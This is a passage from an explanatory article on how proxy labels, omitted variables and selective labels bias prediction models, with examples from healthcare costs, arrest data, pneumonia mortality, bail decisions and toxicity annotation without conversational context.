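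Researchers still use cost as a prediction target. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* studied patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and checked its cost model for bias by comparing predicted and actual costs in each racial group. That check can find errors in predicting cost, but the hospital's algorithm would have passed it.

### Changes in US rules

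Auerbach and colleagues designed their test with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act in mind. Title VI bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Under the government's regulations, this covered *disparate impact*, meaning a policy that harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it. A hospital could defend such a policy as necessary for a legitimate purpose, but would lose if a less discriminatory alternative served that purpose equally well. Whether such an alternative existed would depend on whether the hospital's purpose was to find patients who were sick or patients whose care was expensive.

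In July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026), which would probably have enforced the law against a hospital, announced a final rule that ends disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the rule took effect immediately, without a public comment period. The Department of Justice (2025) had made the same change to its regulations in December 2025. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but it would be hard to prove when an algorithm doesn't use race and its makers chose cost as the stand-in label because it was convenient.

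A separate rule, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, prohibits discrimination through medical decision tools and requires healthcare providers to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. The hospital's algorithm used age and sex, so a provider would have reason to examine it. But checking the inputs would not reveal the racial bias, which came from the label. Providers had to comply by May 2025, though the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the government's enforcement plans as unclear.

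Hospitals may also find it harder to learn how a tool was built. From January 2025, certified health-record software that included a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including what data it was trained on. A rule finalised in October 2026 removes that requirement (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*). The change is part of a deregulatory package that the government expects to save $1.5 billion (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

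### How policing enters the record

Before an arrest can happen, someone has to report an offence or an officer has to notice it, and the police then have to identify and find a suspect. In a national survey of crime victims, only about two in five violent incidents in 2019 were reported to the police.

Police often discover drug and traffic offences by looking for them, so the number of arrests depends partly on where officers look. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for offences like these. A model trained on such arrests would overestimate how often minorities offend relative to other people.

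For this reason, many researchers who evaluate risk scores prefer to use arrests for violent crime, and some evidence supports them. Victims' reports of violent crime show roughly the same racial mix of offenders as arrests do. Earlier studies of reported violent crime also found that police arrested Black offenders at lower rates than White offenders. And officers have less discretion over whether to make an arrest when the offence is violent. But similar average arrest rates for two groups don't mean that arrest is equally likely for every offence or in every place.

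### Reported violence and arrests in 16 states

Fogliato and colleagues tested this using an FBI database in which police agencies describe the incidents they know about, whether or not they make an arrest. They analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents from 2007 to 2016 in 16 states, all involving one offender and one victim, each recorded as either Black or White.

The table shows the share of reported offences that led to an arrest. The last column averages the differences within each state, in percentage points.

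| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 |

For robbery and assault, police arrested White offenders more often, the opposite of the usual concern about arrest data. For murder and rape, the differences within states were small. Arrest rates also varied widely by offence, regardless of the offender's race, with police making arrests in roughly seven in ten murders but only about a quarter of rapes.

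Much of the racial gap came from geography. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Police in each area arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and 5 percent of those with a White offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide figure for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

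This explained only part of the gap. South Carolina had no such contrast between its main cities and their surroundings, and in many states some of the gap remained within individual police agencies.

Fogliato and colleagues also used regression to account for the details of each incident, such as injuries, weapons and whether the victim knew the offender. White offenders still had about 27 percent higher odds of arrest for robbery and very slightly higher odds for assault. However, no single number for the effect of race would describe the data well, because the result depended on which incidents they gave the most weight. White offenders were typically more likely to be arrested than Black offenders when the victim was White, but this difference was smaller or reversed when the victim was Black.

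Low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders have at least two plausible explanations. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, particularly less serious ones. Residents who distrust the police, sometimes because of earlier mistreatment, may also be less willing to help them. The data include little about police effort or witnesses' cooperation, so they can't be used to determine how much each contributes. Local recording practices and arrest laws may also affect the rates. For instance, if some agencies leave out incidents that didn't end in an arrest, their arrest rates will look too high.

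The study has other limits. It counts only crimes known to the police, and the 16 states do not represent the whole country. Most Hispanic people appear in the data as White. Some of the people arrested will have been innocent.

### From arrest rates to risk scores

Suppose two men, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40 percent chance of committing another simple assault that someone reports. At the arrest rates above, the chance of rearrest is about 10 percent for the Memphis man and 22 percent for the Nashville man. A model trained to predict rearrest that could distinguish the cities would give the Nashville man about twice the score for the same risk of reoffending.

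Differences in arrest rates between offences have the same effect. Rapes lead to arrest less often than aggravated assaults, so a model trained to predict arrests may give a lower risk score to someone likely to commit another rape than to someone equally likely to commit another aggravated assault. Fogliato and colleagues warn that this could encourage courts to be too lenient with sex offenders.

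Arrests also affect the inputs of risk models, which commonly include a person's criminal history. Prior arrests undercount prior offences, especially for people who offend often. Some of these people commit more than 100 crimes a year, with a low chance of arrest for each. Residents of closely policed neighbourhoods tend to have more past arrests and more future ones. A model can then look accurate partly because the same policing produced both its inputs and its label.

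A model that predicts rearrest for any offence would combine drug arrests, which probably overstate Black people's offending relative to White people's, with arrests for assault and robbery, which in these states tended to understate it. So raising or lowering every Black defendant's score by the same amount could make the errors worse for many people.

It also complicates the earlier re-analysis of COMPAS, which assumed that the missing reoffenders were White. In the 16 states, police were more likely to miss Black offenders in cases of assault and robbery. This doesn't directly contradict the re-analysis, because the COMPAS data came from a Florida county outside those states and included other kinds of crime.

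### Comparing the two proxies

Excluding race from the inputs fixes neither proxy, but spending is much easier to check than arrests. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare spending with diagnoses and test results for the same patients. Those measures, though imperfect, all showed bias in the same direction, as did the manufacturer's national data. The error in arrest data varies with the offence and the place, so a finding from Memphis may be wrong in Nashville.

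The errors also harm different people. A patient whose illness produces little spending gets a low score and may lose access to care. A defendant whose offences rarely lead to arrest also gets a low score, but this benefits him and puts his possible victims at risk. For the assaults in Fogliato and colleagues' data, at least four in five victims were the same race as the offender, so underestimating risk among Black defendants in Memphis would mainly endanger other Black residents.

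Arrest is also harder than cost to defend as a goal in its own right. An insurer has an interest in cost, even if cost is a poor measure of illness. A court deciding whether to release someone wants to know whether that person will commit a crime, and the chance of arrest matters mostly as evidence of that.

Better evidence about offending would have to come from outside the arrest records. The FBI database isn't enough on its own, because it has no identifiers for following one offender over time. In some studies, people report their own crimes, which can include offences the police never discovered. But most of these studies have followed young people in particular places, so the answers may be of little use to a court considering a 40-year-old in Memphis. One long-running project, for example, followed adolescents in Philadelphia and in Maricopa County, Arizona.

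## Context missing from the case record

Spending and arrests are unreliable labels because institutions respond differently to people with the same illness or the same behaviour. A model can also make errors when its label is almost perfect. Hospitals rarely make mistakes about whether a patient died, yet in the 1990s several models trained on pneumonia deaths associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Their inputs included which patients had asthma, but not how doctors had treated them.

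### Asthma and pneumonia

Researchers on a project based at the University of Pittsburgh wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods for predicting which patients would die. The data described 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s, about 11 percent of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 inputs, including age, test results and other illnesses such as asthma, but none described the treatment patients received.

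The models appeared to perform well on 4,352 held-out patients. Of the roughly 30 percent that each model rated as lowest risk, fewer than 1.5 percent died.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a danger that such tests could not reveal. One of the project's methods learned if-then rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Outside hospital, their risk is much higher than average.

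AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on the same case, suggests another explanation, that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and get help faster. Both explanations rest on doctors' judgement. The project's inputs did not include intensive care or how long patients had waited, so its data can't show how much each contributed.

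The researchers hoped to run a clinical trial, and their most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could have corrected the network for asthma too, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but other errors would have been hard to find. If doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, the network might have recommended sending them home.

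Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the 14,199 patients. It graphs each input's effect on the predicted risk separately, and it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains those too, though they had not yet investigated. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no result from a blood urea test, which can indicate kidney damage, probably because doctors don't usually order the test for people who look healthy. The missing result therefore gave the model some information about the doctor's impression of the patient, which the record left out.

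### How an omitted variable changes the weights

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom have asthma. Of the patients with asthma, 5 percent would die with intensive care and 20 percent without it. Of the other 900, 10 percent would die either way.

If every asthmatic patient gets intensive care and nobody else does, the records show 5 deaths among the 100 asthmatic patients and 90 among the 900 others. A model trained on these records will rate the asthmatic patients as the safest. If the hospital then sends those 100 patients home, 20 of them will die instead of 5, and total deaths will rise from 95 to 110.

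Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. Leaving aside a constant, suppose that the outcome is

y = βx + γz

where x is in the data and z is not. Suppose also that when x rises by one, z rises by δ on average. A model without z can then do no better than to replace z with δx, which gives

y = βx + γδx = (β + γδ)x

So training gives x the weight β + γδ, which combines its own effect with part of the effect of z.

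In the hospital, x is 1 for patients with asthma and z is 1 for patients in intensive care. Without intensive care, asthma adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death (β = 10). Intensive care lowers an asthmatic patient's risk by 15 points (γ = −15). All the asthmatic patients receive it and none of the others do (δ = 1). The weight on asthma is therefore 10 − 15 = −5, which is the difference in the records. If only two-thirds of the asthmatic patients had received intensive care, the weight would be 10 − 10 = 0, and asthma would seem irrelevant to the risk of death. The bias disappears if the treatment has no effect (γ = 0) or if patients with and without asthma receive it equally often (δ = 0).

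Recording the treatment would not fix the model in this example, because the columns for asthma and intensive care would be identical. The 5-point difference could come from asthma adding 10 points and intensive care removing 15, or from asthma adding nothing and intensive care removing 5. To tell these apart, researchers would need data on asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care. But Caruana and colleagues point out that changing people's care just to get a cleaner dataset is usually unethical.

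### When the omission matters

A weight of −5 is right for some purposes. If the hospital wants to forecast next year's deaths and doesn't plan to change how it treats anyone, it should expect 5 percent of its asthmatic pneumonia patients to die. A model that predicted 20 percent would be wrong. The company that compiled the Pittsburgh project's data had a similar purpose, mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were.

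The prediction becomes dangerous when someone uses it to decide who gets the treatment, because that changes δ and the old weight no longer applies. The Pittsburgh researchers Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned of this risk in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Because the data covered only inpatients, the model had learned to predict death in hospital. Using it to send people home would assume that patients at low risk in hospital would be at no higher risk at home. The researchers planned to check this against a separate study that included people treated at home.

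A model can also fail at a new hospital that treats patients differently. If a third of the asthmatic patients there receive intensive care, 15 percent of all asthmatic patients at the hospital will die, but the model will still predict 5 percent.

Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, found differences of this sort in electronic records from several healthcare providers. She compared diabetes models trained on patients from a large hospital and a smaller one. Some doctors were more likely than others to ask patients to fast for a blood test, which affected who was diagnosed with impaired fasting glucose. Some hospitals also recorded obesity as a diagnosis more often, even when patients had similar body mass indexes. As a result, an input that predicted diabetes well at one hospital could be much less useful at another. Most inputs meant the same thing at both hospitals, so Bastani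 could correct the large hospital's model with data from relatively few patients at the smaller one.

Unrecorded treatment is harder to correct for. Bastani cites earlier research in which models built from electronic records were misleading because doctors' interventions had not been recorded. A doctor may persuade a patient to change his diet, for example, and the record will show only that a man with several risk factors stayed healthy. A model trained on many such records will underestimate the risk for similar men whose doctors give no advice. Researchers can sometimes recover the missing information by reading doctors' notes and relabelling patients by hand, but this is too expensive for most large datasets.

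Treatment can move a proxy label and what it is meant to measure in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a programme that raises patients' medical costs while improving their health. If the label is cost and the data don't show who joined the programme, the patients it helped most may look like the sickest.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

The Pittsburgh data included an outcome for every pneumonia patient, even if treatment had changed it, but in bail decisions many outcomes are missing. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant should go free until the trial. The records later show whether a released defendant came back to court and whether the police arrested him again, but nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

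This is the problem of *selective labels*. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as the difficulty of evaluating a new system with data from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

Judges see defendants and hear from their lawyers, so they use information that isn't in the file. This makes missing outcomes matter more, because a model can't tell which defendants looked the same to the judge. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge sees that 60 of them have brought relatives who promise to get them to court, and releases only those 60. Six of them, or 10 percent, miss their court dates. If the judge had released the other 40, 16 of them, or 40 percent, would have missed theirs.

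| | Released | Jailed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Would miss court if free | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Rate | 10% | 40% | 22% |
| Outcome in the data | yes | no | only for the 60 |

A model trained on the released defendants will predict 10 percent for everyone with this file. If the court releases people based on that score, 22 percent of them will miss court. Testing the model on held-out cases won't reveal the error, because those cases also include only people the judge chose to release.

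The judge's unrecorded reasons may also have nothing to do with risk. If he jailed the 40 because he was in a bad mood, the 60 are a fair sample and the model's prediction is about right, but the files would look the same as if he had jailed the 40 for reasons related to risk.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to compare a model with judges without guessing the missing outcomes. The method, called *contraction*, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges will see similar defendants. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the same idea to study bail in New York City.

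For example, the lenient judge might release 90 out of 100 defendants and the strict judge 80. The researchers use the model to pick the 10 defendants with the highest risk scores from the lenient judge's 90. They then treat those 10 as jailed, which leaves 80 released.

| Per 100 defendants | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge, then model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 80 | 80 |
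| Missed court | 18 | 14 | 12 |

Six of the 10 defendants the model picked had missed court, so detaining those 10 lowers the number who missed court from 18 to 12. The strict judge also released 80 people, but 14 of them missed court. In this invented case, the model chose the extra detentions better than the strict judge did, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

The approach assumes that the court assigns cases at random, at least among those heard at the same place and time. Otherwise, the strict judge may have had riskier defendants. It also assumes that the judges differ in leniency but not in other ways that affect the outcome, such as how closely they order defendants to be supervised after release.

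The lenient judge had met the defendants and chosen the first 10 to jail, so the third column describes a judge and a model working in sequence. That column can't show what would happen if the model made every decision, or if it released people whom even the most lenient judge would have jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a model could help New York courts jail fewer people without increasing crime. A judge may have good reasons to reject that conclusion, because he may care about more than the outcome the model predicts. For instance, he might release a single parent despite some risk that she would miss court, because jail would leave her children without care. Guerdan and colleagues use the term *omitted-payoffs bias* for evaluations that ignore such aims.

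D'Amour says that more recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues has improved on the rules of thumb researchers use to evaluate systems under selective labels, and has demonstrated more efficient statistical methods in a real criminal-justice setting.

### Why adding information can backfire

If missing information causes these errors, collecting more of it seems sensible. In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024), law professor Julian Nyarko describes the usual reasoning, which is to give the model as much data as possible because it can't hurt. This is true when the label is correct and there are plenty of examples, because a useful input improves the predictions and training can give a useless one no weight.

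Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that the reasoning can fail when the label is a proxy. Their main example is a model that predicts arrests when a court wants to know about offending. The model already uses a person's past arrests, and they ask whether it should also use his neighbourhood.

Suppose police catch 10 percent of offences in one district and 5 percent in another. In both districts, half the people of interest commit ten offences a year and half commit two. The table shows what to expect from people who had exactly one arrest last year, if arrests occur at random at those rates.

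| People with one arrest last year | Closely policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being a frequent offender | 69% | 77% |
| Expected offences this year | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Expected arrests this year | 0.75 | 0.41 |

People in the lightly policed district usually commit more offences per arrest, so a person there with one arrest is more likely to be a frequent offender. But the people in the closely policed district will have more arrests this year, because the police there catch twice the share of offences. A model that uses the district to predict arrests will therefore score them almost twice as high, although they probably offend slightly less. Without the district, the model would give everyone in the table the same score, which would better reflect how often they offend.

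### The theorem

The theorem states when this happens. In the notation of the earlier sections, Y\* is the construct and Y is the proxy label. X stands for the inputs the model already has, and Z for the one that its developers might add. Let F be the prediction of the full model, E[Y | X, Z]. The simple model predicts E[Y | X]. If we measure both models' squared errors against the construct, then

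error of full model − error of simple model = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(F, Y\* | X)]

The difference between the first two terms on the right is the improvement in predicting the proxy from adding Z to the model. It is never negative, and it equals the average variance that Z adds to the predictions among people with the same X. This variance counts against the full model unless the added variation in the predictions follows the construct. The last term measures this with a covariance, which is positive if people with higher predictions also have higher values of Y\*.

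If the covariance is zero or negative, the simple model is at least as accurate, and it is strictly more accurate if Z changes the predictions at all. A corollary covers a single input with a linear effect on the prediction. Developers should leave this input out if, among people with the same X, it is related to the proxy but is either unrelated to the construct or related to it in the opposite direction.

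The equation also implies that including Z improves the model only if the construct rises by more than half a point, on average, for each point that Z adds to the prediction. An input can therefore make the model worse even if it is related to the construct in the right direction.

The pneumonia example fits the theorem if we treat death in hospital as a proxy for the construct, the risk of dying at home. Asthma lowers the proxy by 5 points and raises the construct by 10, so the hospital should leave asthma out of the model's inputs. The model would then predict 9.5 percent for everyone, and its average squared error in estimating the risk at home would fall by half. But asthmatic patients would still get a predicted risk less than half their true risk of 20 percent, because leaving out an input doesn't supply the missing context.

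Random error has no such effect. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove this for a proxy that equals the construct plus noise S, where S is unrelated to any of the inputs. The full model then predicts

E[Y | X, Z] = E[Y\* | X, Z] + E[S]

which is the best possible prediction of the construct, shifted by a constant. Adding inputs can only help or make no difference. So the case for using all available data depends on whether the label's errors are related to the inputs. Developers can calculate how Z is related to the proxy from their data, but they usually have to make an assumption about how it is related to the construct.

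### Tests on felony cases and hospital patients

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel tested how much such assumptions matter using 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained a simple model to predict rearrest from a defendant's age and number of past arrests, and a full model that also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

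The rearrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate the offences because no one knows who reoffended without being caught. They varied how likely defendants from the heavily policed districts were to reoffend, compared with defendants from elsewhere of the same age and with the same number of past arrests. The simple model predicted offending better when they assumed this likelihood was lower, and the full model did better when they assumed it was sufficiently higher.

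This exercise can't establish which model a court should use, because the answer depends on the assumption. It does show what a court would have to believe to justify including the neighbourhood. Outside evidence can sometimes narrow the range of plausible assumptions. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel cite a study that estimated speeding from mobile phone movements, a kind of record that few other offences leave. Even after accounting for actual speeding, the study found that the rate at which police issued tickets varied between neighbourhoods.

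The researchers also studied the same hospital patients as Obermeyer and colleagues, and trained two models to predict medical costs. The full model had 150 inputs. The simple model had 128, because it left out past medical costs and demographic information such as age, sex and race. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

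Although the simple model used the same flawed label, it found more of these high-need patients at every programme size the researchers tried, and it also selected more Black patients. Removing inputs may therefore help a hospital that has only cost data, although the researchers needed health data to know it had worked.

Past spending probably helps predict how ill a patient is, even after a model takes current diagnoses into account. It may still have done harm because it predicts future spending much better than future illness, which is the situation the half-point rule describes. The experiment can't confirm this because it removed past costs and demographics together.

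The evidence has two other weaknesses. The result comes from a synthetic version of the data, which Obermeyer and colleagues released to protect patients' privacy. The synthetic data imitates the statistical patterns in the original, so the result may not match the real patients exactly. The count of chronic diseases also misses undiagnosed illness, as it did in the original study. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the simple model's advantage was probably larger than it appeared.

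### Inputs that reveal the group

The neighbourhood in the arrest model both is a proxy feature and has its own effect on the label. In the label-flipping experiments described earlier, Ceccon and colleagues also tested how such features combine with label bias.

They first trained a separate model to guess each person's group from the other inputs. A score of 0.5 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it always ranked members of one group above members of the other. The last column below shows how much the gap between the groups' true positive rates changed when they flipped all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative.

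| Prediction and groups | How well the inputs reveal the group | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, by sex | 1.00 | +0.47 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.99 | +0.27 |
| Local violent crime rate, by ethnicity | 0.98 | +0.34 |
| Income, by sex | 0.93 | +0.47 |
| Skin conditions, by skin tone | 0.89 | +0.19 |
| Credit risk, by age | 0.79 | +0.18 |
| Reoffending, by ethnicity | 0.69 | −0.02 |
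| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.68 | +0.04 |

In the last two rows, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

The flipped labels did the most damage where the inputs revealed the group almost perfectly, but comparing datasets can't prove that the proxy features were the cause, since the datasets differ in many other ways. Ceccon and colleagues therefore also removed features one at a time within individual datasets, starting with the one most strongly related to group membership. As the remaining features revealed less about the group, the flipped labels had less effect on the gap. This change was larger for the income data, which had strong proxy features to begin with, than for the employment data.

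A smaller gap between groups is not always an improvement. Here, the gap stayed fairly small partly because the model became worse for both groups. When a model can't tell which group someone belongs to, false labels for one group also affect its predictions for the other. In the employment data, flipping the disadvantaged group's labels also reduced the share of employed people in the advantaged group whom the model identified. The credit and reoffending data showed a similar pattern.

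Ceccon and colleagues used these results to design a *Data Bias Profile*, a set of three measurements that developers can make before they use a dataset. The first compares the sizes of the groups. The second tests for label bias by checking whether a model is worse at separating positive from negative cases in the disadvantaged group. The third is the score for how well the inputs predict group membership. When the researchers added one type of bias to a dataset, the measurement designed for that type responded.

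The second measurement is the least reliable, because it relies on the same labels that may be wrong. In the experiments, Ceccon and colleagues flipped some of the group's positive labels without regard to the other inputs, which makes the remaining labels harder to predict. Real errors may be more regular. If a clinic never recorded illness in patients who lived more than an hour away, a model could learn that pattern easily, and the false labels might be as predictable as the true ones.

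## Context missing from what annotators see

In the pneumonia data, the hospitals recorded deaths correctly, and the errors came from what the model's inputs left out. Annotators who label online comments often lack context, so their labels can be wrong before any model is trained on them. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) listed ten public datasets of toxic or abusive language. In seven, the annotators had judged each message without seeing the surrounding conversation.

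### From a conversation to a label

Researchers who build such a dataset usually start by taking comments out of their threads. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, give the example of "Keep the hell out", which sounds hostile unless the annotator knows that someone had just asked for the title of a film with "hell out" in it. Removing the thread can also hide an insult. "Great argument!" looks like praise, but on one Wikipedia discussion page it was a reply to a comment that included "you're inherently stupid", so it was probably sarcastic.

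The dataset usually also leaves out who wrote the text. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group among themselves as a sign of friendship, while the same slur from an outsider may be abuse. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) notes that whether a use is harmful often depends on the speaker's social identity.

Annotators also may not know where or on what occasion a comment was made. "Why did they elect a sick person?" could be a sincere question about someone's health. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), it referred to a Serbian politician who had struggled during an interview, and human annotators labelled it toxic. The date can matter too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) recounts that popular entertainment in the early 2000s made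 a common homophobic slur seem acceptable, and that attitudes changed in the mid-2010s. Annotators who have to judge how readers at the time would have taken a joke need to know when it was posted.

The annotators then read the text with short instructions, which may not cover the example they are labeling. Suppose someone posts a threat she has received and asks for help. An annotator whose instructions ask only whether the words are threatening would label the post as threatening. The rules in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a project that labels expressions of grievance, instead give quoted or condemned content a score of zero unless the surrounding post endorses it.

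Even small changes to the task affect the labels. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, describe an experiment with five designs of one labelling task. Depending on the design, annotators marked between 52 and 59 percent of the items as offensive and between 27 and 34 percent as hate speech. The order of the items also matters, because one item can affect how annotators judge the next.

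Finally, the researchers reduce several people's ratings to one label, so a model trained on that label gets no information about how the raters split. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) uses Civil Comments, a large archive of comments from news sites, in which most comments have four raters. It counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters say so. A two-two split is therefore toxic, but it would be non-toxic under a rule that required more than half.

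Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) argue in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* that researchers tend to blame annotators for problems that come from the design of the task. This matters for missing context because even a careful annotator can't restore a thread that the researchers have removed.

### Showing annotators the conversation

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested how often seeing the thread changes a label, using 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group of paid online workers saw each comment alone. A separate group also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged every comment. The label differed for 13 comments, or 5.2 percent. Nine of these were labeled toxic only with the context, and four only without it.

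Xenos and colleagues followed this up with 10,000 comments from Civil Comments. The original raters had seen each comment alone, and the researchers showed it to five new raters together with the previous comment. Again, about 5 percent of the yes/no labels changed. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3 percent of comments and rose for 9.6 percent, so when context changed the share, it usually lowered it. The paper describes this as consistent with the Wikipedia results, but those went in the opposite direction.

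Context greatly changed the ratings of some comments. In one, the commenter asked whether a petrol-station worker should be able to refuse to pump fuel for a gay man. When raters saw the comment alone, 60 percent called it toxic, but none did when they saw that it was a rebuttal to someone defending bakers who refuse to make cakes for gay weddings. The share of raters who called "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic rose from 37 to 80 percent when they saw the taunt before it.

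Neither study compared two groups who had both seen the comments alone, so some of the changes may be ordinary disagreement between different people. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, collected labels for 8,018 tweets with and without the earlier tweets in the thread. They reduced the effect of such disagreement by using the same pool of workers both times, about three months apart.

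| | Wikipedia discussions | News comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context shown | previous comment and title | previous comment | all earlier tweets found |
| Toxic or abusive without context | 4.4% | 7.2% | 18% |
| Toxic or abusive with context | 6.4% | 1.2% | 10% |

The figures for news comments are Yue's, from nearly all of the comments that Xenos and colleagues used.

The tweets give the best evidence that context often shows a message isn't abusive. The correlation between the presence of a swear word and an abusive label was 0.77 when workers couldn't see the thread and 0.39 when they could. For example, one person wrote "I'm fucking hanging up now" in reply to a friend who had joked about an angry phone call he was going to make.

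Menini and colleagues also found fewer abusive labels in longer threads. When workers saw the context, they labeled 12 percent of tweets abusive if there was one earlier tweet and 6 percent if there were six or more. But when workers saw the tweets alone, they also labeled fewer of those from the longer threads abusive (14 percent, compared with 20 percent), so the extra context explains only part of the difference.

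It isn't clear why the Wikipedia results went the other way. The sample was small, and only 11 of the 250 comments looked toxic without context. Context made 4 of those 11 look non-toxic and 9 of the other 239 look toxic, so a comment that looked toxic was still far more likely to change label than one that looked harmless. The tone of the conversation probably matters too. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) found that context mainly changed labels from toxic to non-toxic, and attributes this to surrounding comments that were mostly positive or neutral.

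### How much the missing thread matters

About 95 percent of the labels in the first two studies stayed the same, which supports the simpler task of labelling comments without the thread. Most comments are plainly harmless, and some are abusive in any conversation. Showing the thread also costs more, and workers may not read it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried including more of the earlier comments, workers tended to ignore the context completely.

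However, measuring the problem as a share of all comments understates it for the people whose comments get flagged. The number of tweets labeled abusive fell from 1,472 to 800 when workers saw the context, so at least 672 (46 percent) of the tweets labeled abusive without context lost that label.

The evidence that context improves classifiers is weaker. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained some models on 10,000 comments labelled alone and others on 10,000 different comments labelled in context, then tested all of them on labels made in context. Neither training on labels made in context nor giving the model the previous comment helped consistently. A model based on Google's language model BERT ranked a toxic comment above a non-toxic one 76 percent of the time when trained on labels made without context, and 73 percent when trained on labels made with it. Giving the previous comment to Perspective,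 Google's widely used toxicity scorer, raised its result from 79 to 82 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, and each test used a fifth of them, or about 30. Xenos and colleagues later found that the previous comment did reduce Perspective's errors, but only on comments where context had changed the raters' score by at least 20 percentage points. In the full dataset, the comments that didn't depend on context hid the improvement.

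Later results are mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites several studies in which context raised F1 by 2 to 6 points, and others in which general context made no difference or made the results worse. F1 is a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

A classifier can score higher on worse labels. According to Xenos and colleagues, the classifiers that Menini and colleagues tested did much worse when they used the thread and the labels from annotators who had seen it. The labels made without context followed swearing so closely that a model could predict many of them by looking for swear words, but being easier to predict doesn't show that they were more accurate.

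Since relatively few comments depend on the thread, researchers could show annotators the context only where it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, how much context would change its score. Of the 250 comments the model ranked highest, 99 were sensitive to context, compared with 43 of 250 random ones. Using the model makes adding context more efficient, but more than half of its choices were false alarms.

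### Telling annotators about the author

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested a different kind of context, dialect. African American English is a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 percent, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

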